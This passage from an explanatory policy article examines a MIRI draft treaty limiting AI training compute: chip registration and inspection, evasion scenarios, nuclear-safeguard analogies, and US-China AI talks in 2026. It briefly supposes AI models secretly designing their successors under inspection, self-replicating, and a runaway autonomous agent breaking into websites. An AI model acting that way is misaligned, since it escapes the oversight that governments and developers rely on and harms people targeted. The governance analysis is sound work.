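- Government (Article III): the United States and China form the first executive council, and each has a veto. A technical body does the daily work.
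- Training (Article IV): parties ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and further training of existing models beyond 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Chips (Articles V to VII): any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory and check how their owners use them.
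- Research (Articles VIII and IX): parties restrict work on more efficient training, decentralised training and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.
- Inspections (Article X): inspectors can visit suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, and whistleblowers receive asylum.
- Disputes (Article XI): a party accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions.
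- Force (Article XII): as a last resort, parties may sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment of anyone building superintelligence, even in a country outside the treaty.

Article II avoids the main difficulty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that legality depends on purpose. Inspectors can estimate how many calculations a training run used, whereas nobody could test whether an AI system is able to destroy humanity.

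The training limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. A developer training a model with 27 billion parameters could use only about 6 trillion tokens of text, roughly a sixth of what Alibaba used for an earlier generation. Nobody could legally train another Qwen3.6-27B from scratch, but the existing model would remain available because Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using published weights. It also runs on a single chip, far below the size at which monitoring begins. The treaty would therefore do much more to limit self-improvement than to limit self-replication by existing models.

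Article X is a serious weakness in the draft because it requires the whole executive council to consent to an inspection of a suspected site. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to the technical body's information.

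Article XII would be hard to use against either of the two strongest parties. The threat of force might deter a small country, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Many lawyers would also reject the draft's claim that the right of self-defence covers attacks to prevent a danger that may be years away. The treaty would therefore last between the two strongest parties only as long as both wanted it to.

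Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful technology, ends the American lead and creates powers that governments could abuse. They reply that an unrestricted race could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That danger is real, but monitoring researchers could still do harm. In the United States, restrictions on research might also conflict with free speech. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb could have settled whether the government may suppress technical information that private citizens work out for themselves, but the government dropped the case.

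### How inspectors would count chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them, using machines that only ASML supplies. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to cover.

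Under the draft, verification would work like this:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers its large groups of chips, with their locations, types and serial numbers. It updates the register every 90 days.
2. Governments look for undeclared chips by comparing the register with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with people who build data centres.
3. Inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip stays on the register until inspectors have certified its destruction.
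4. At each site, inspectors and cameras watch the equipment, and instruments measure its power use, heat and network traffic. The owner declares what the chips are doing, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.
5. If nobody can establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner switches it off.

The fourth step depends on distinguishing between training a model and running a finished one. Chips that train a large model together need to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slower cables could make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because much of its computing consists of running the model while it practises.

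On-chip mechanisms could eventually replace some inspectors. A chip might report how its owner was using it, or stop working unless it received regular permission. Scher and colleagues expect it would take two to five years to make such mechanisms secure against a competent government, and one or two more to add them to existing chips. Until then, the draft relies on people with physical access to the chips. Companies could keep their data centres, but smaller owners might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

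### What a count would miss

A country could hide some of its chips. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think investigators could find a secret site, and how long its chips would take to complete training runs of two sizes, assuming the chips work at half their maximum speed. The larger run, 10^26 calculations, is the size at which the American state laws begin to apply.

| Size of the site, in H100 chips | How easily investigators could find it | Time for 10^24 calculations | Time for 10^26 calculations |
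|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably possible | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |

A secret site with 1,000 chips could thus break the treaty's limit within two weeks, but would need years for a training run on the scale of the largest recent models. Inspectors could probably prevent a secret run of that size. Enforcing the treaty's lower limit against a determined government would be much harder. Such a government could also spread its chips among ordinary buildings. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and could reach the limit in about a week if the slow connections between them caused no delay. In practice the delays would be long, which is why the draft restricts research on decentralised training.

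Even if every chip were counted, better algorithms would gradually make monitoring less effective. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that could stay outside monitoring, would need about two years to perform 10^24 calculations. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. At the highest estimate of past progress, tenfold a year, they would reach that point after only two years. Governments could lower the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it is possible.

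Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which they regard as unfortunate but necessary. Inspectors would find these restrictions much harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the work. Governments could interview those people and notice if many of them suddenly changed jobs. But a few researchers working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might escape attention.

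Research done by AI on permitted chips is an even bigger gap in the draft treaty. The draft allows companies to keep running existing models, which Scher and colleagues thought reasonable because the models of August 2025 seemed unable to contribute much to building superintelligence. Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 suggests that this is no longer safe to assume. An inspector could confirm that chips were running an approved model without learning that the model was designing its successor. AI companies could screen customers' requests for AI research, much as they already screen for help with biological weapons, but a request to make a training program faster looks much like any other programming task. A treaty signed now would need controls on how people use models as well as on how they train them, and the draft's commentary accepts that controls on use would be more invasive.

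### How far nuclear safeguards are a model

Supporters of chip counting often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA counts plutonium and uranium in "significant quantities". One significant quantity, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. States declare what they hold, and inspectors weigh it, take samples and seal containers. They use more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor over 700 declared facilities.

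Chips resemble nuclear material in that they are scarce, come from a few suppliers, and have mostly peaceful uses. But chips become outdated within a few years, so a hidden stock would lose its value much sooner than a hidden stock of plutonium.

But the analogy with nuclear safeguards fails in several ways. Physics sets a fairly stable minimum for the nuclear material in a bomb, while the number of chips needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors might find nothing missing. Inspectors can detect particles from uranium enrichment on surfaces years later, but a finished training run leaves no comparable trace on a chip.

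An AI treaty would also differ politically from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. An AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading powers first. Each would have to admit the other's inspectors to its most advanced laboratories, where the inspectors could learn valuable secrets.

Nuclear safeguards have not always worked. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the IAEA discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors later gained wider rights to look for undeclared activity. Even so, nuclear safeguards give much more assurance than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

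### Slowing down without a ban

AI companies have proposed less drastic measures. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable option to slow or pause frontier development. Creating this option would not commit anyone to using it, but on-chip mechanisms for verifying a pause would take years to develop, so governments would need to start work long before deciding whether to pause. The proposal therefore makes sense even if a pause is unnecessary today.

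In September the debate turned to the pace of development, with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

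Evaluators embedded in AI laboratories could notice much that a count of chips would miss, such as a new algorithm that had cut the cost of training, or AI agents that were now choosing the experiments. Scher and colleagues point out that two government inspectors are permanently stationed at every American commercial nuclear power plant, and that slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors present. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas an AI company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement. The evaluators would also need some way to inform rival companies and foreign governments without revealing secrets. The MIRI draft would have the United States and China place auditors in high-risk organisations, which would make the auditors independent of those organisations but also make leaks more likely.

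The second step would probably need government authorisation, because competitors that agree among themselves to delay their products may break American antitrust law. OpenAI's proposal that September for shared technical standards avoids this problem, since standards need not restrict output. Companies and governments could use the standards to compare test results and agree on what counts as a serious incident. But the standards would slow development only if someone also made compliance a condition of training or releasing a model.

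### The case against slowing down

According to the news site Arab48, President Trump opposes new rules that might slow AI development and argues that the priority is to beat China, though he says American authorities can intervene when necessary. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

A joint limit would partly answer this objection, since neither side could use the pause to overtake the other. However, the United States would still lose its lead if both countries had to train below the same limit. A president who saw that lead as the country's main protection would reasonably refuse, while someone who thought neither country could control superintelligence would value the lead much less.

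Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay shows that a company can act without a treaty, as Anthropic and OpenAI also did in 2026. But a short delay to one product is easier for a company than a long pause while its competitors continue.

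Other critics, such as Milton Mueller, doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. If they are right, the MIRI treaty would impose decades of restrictions to prevent something impossible. That possibility is a good reason to begin with measures that would be useful either way, such as incident reports and better security for model weights. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

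### The talks in late 2026

The United Nations has so far created forums for discussing AI, but no body with the power to inspect it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is to summarise research without recommending particular policies, and its work excludes military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could still help by defining self-improvement in a way that rival governments accept, or by judging how much companies' own measurements prove.

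China has been more willing than the United States to publicly endorse international rules for AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's offer, made at Davos in January 2025, to discuss robust rules under the UN. MIRI collects such statements because it wants a treaty. None of them shows that China would accept foreign inspectors, but they weaken the claim that Chinese leaders would refuse even to discuss the danger.

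American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before their presidents met, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and set up a separate channel for dealing with AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

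In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that work on an AI dialogue with China had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange advice on testing models before release and on keeping people in command. He said they were still establishing the channel. As of early December, public reports did not make clear whether the November round had taken place.

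Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected modest results. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government might notify the other if an autonomous agent broke into websites in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify notifying the other. In the United States, only state laws contain such rules, and they would not have produced a quick warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

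Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit now. Neither side would have to give up the race to set up a channel for warnings. The channel would need technical staff who can recognise a runaway agent, and a way to describe the danger without revealing how the agent broke in.
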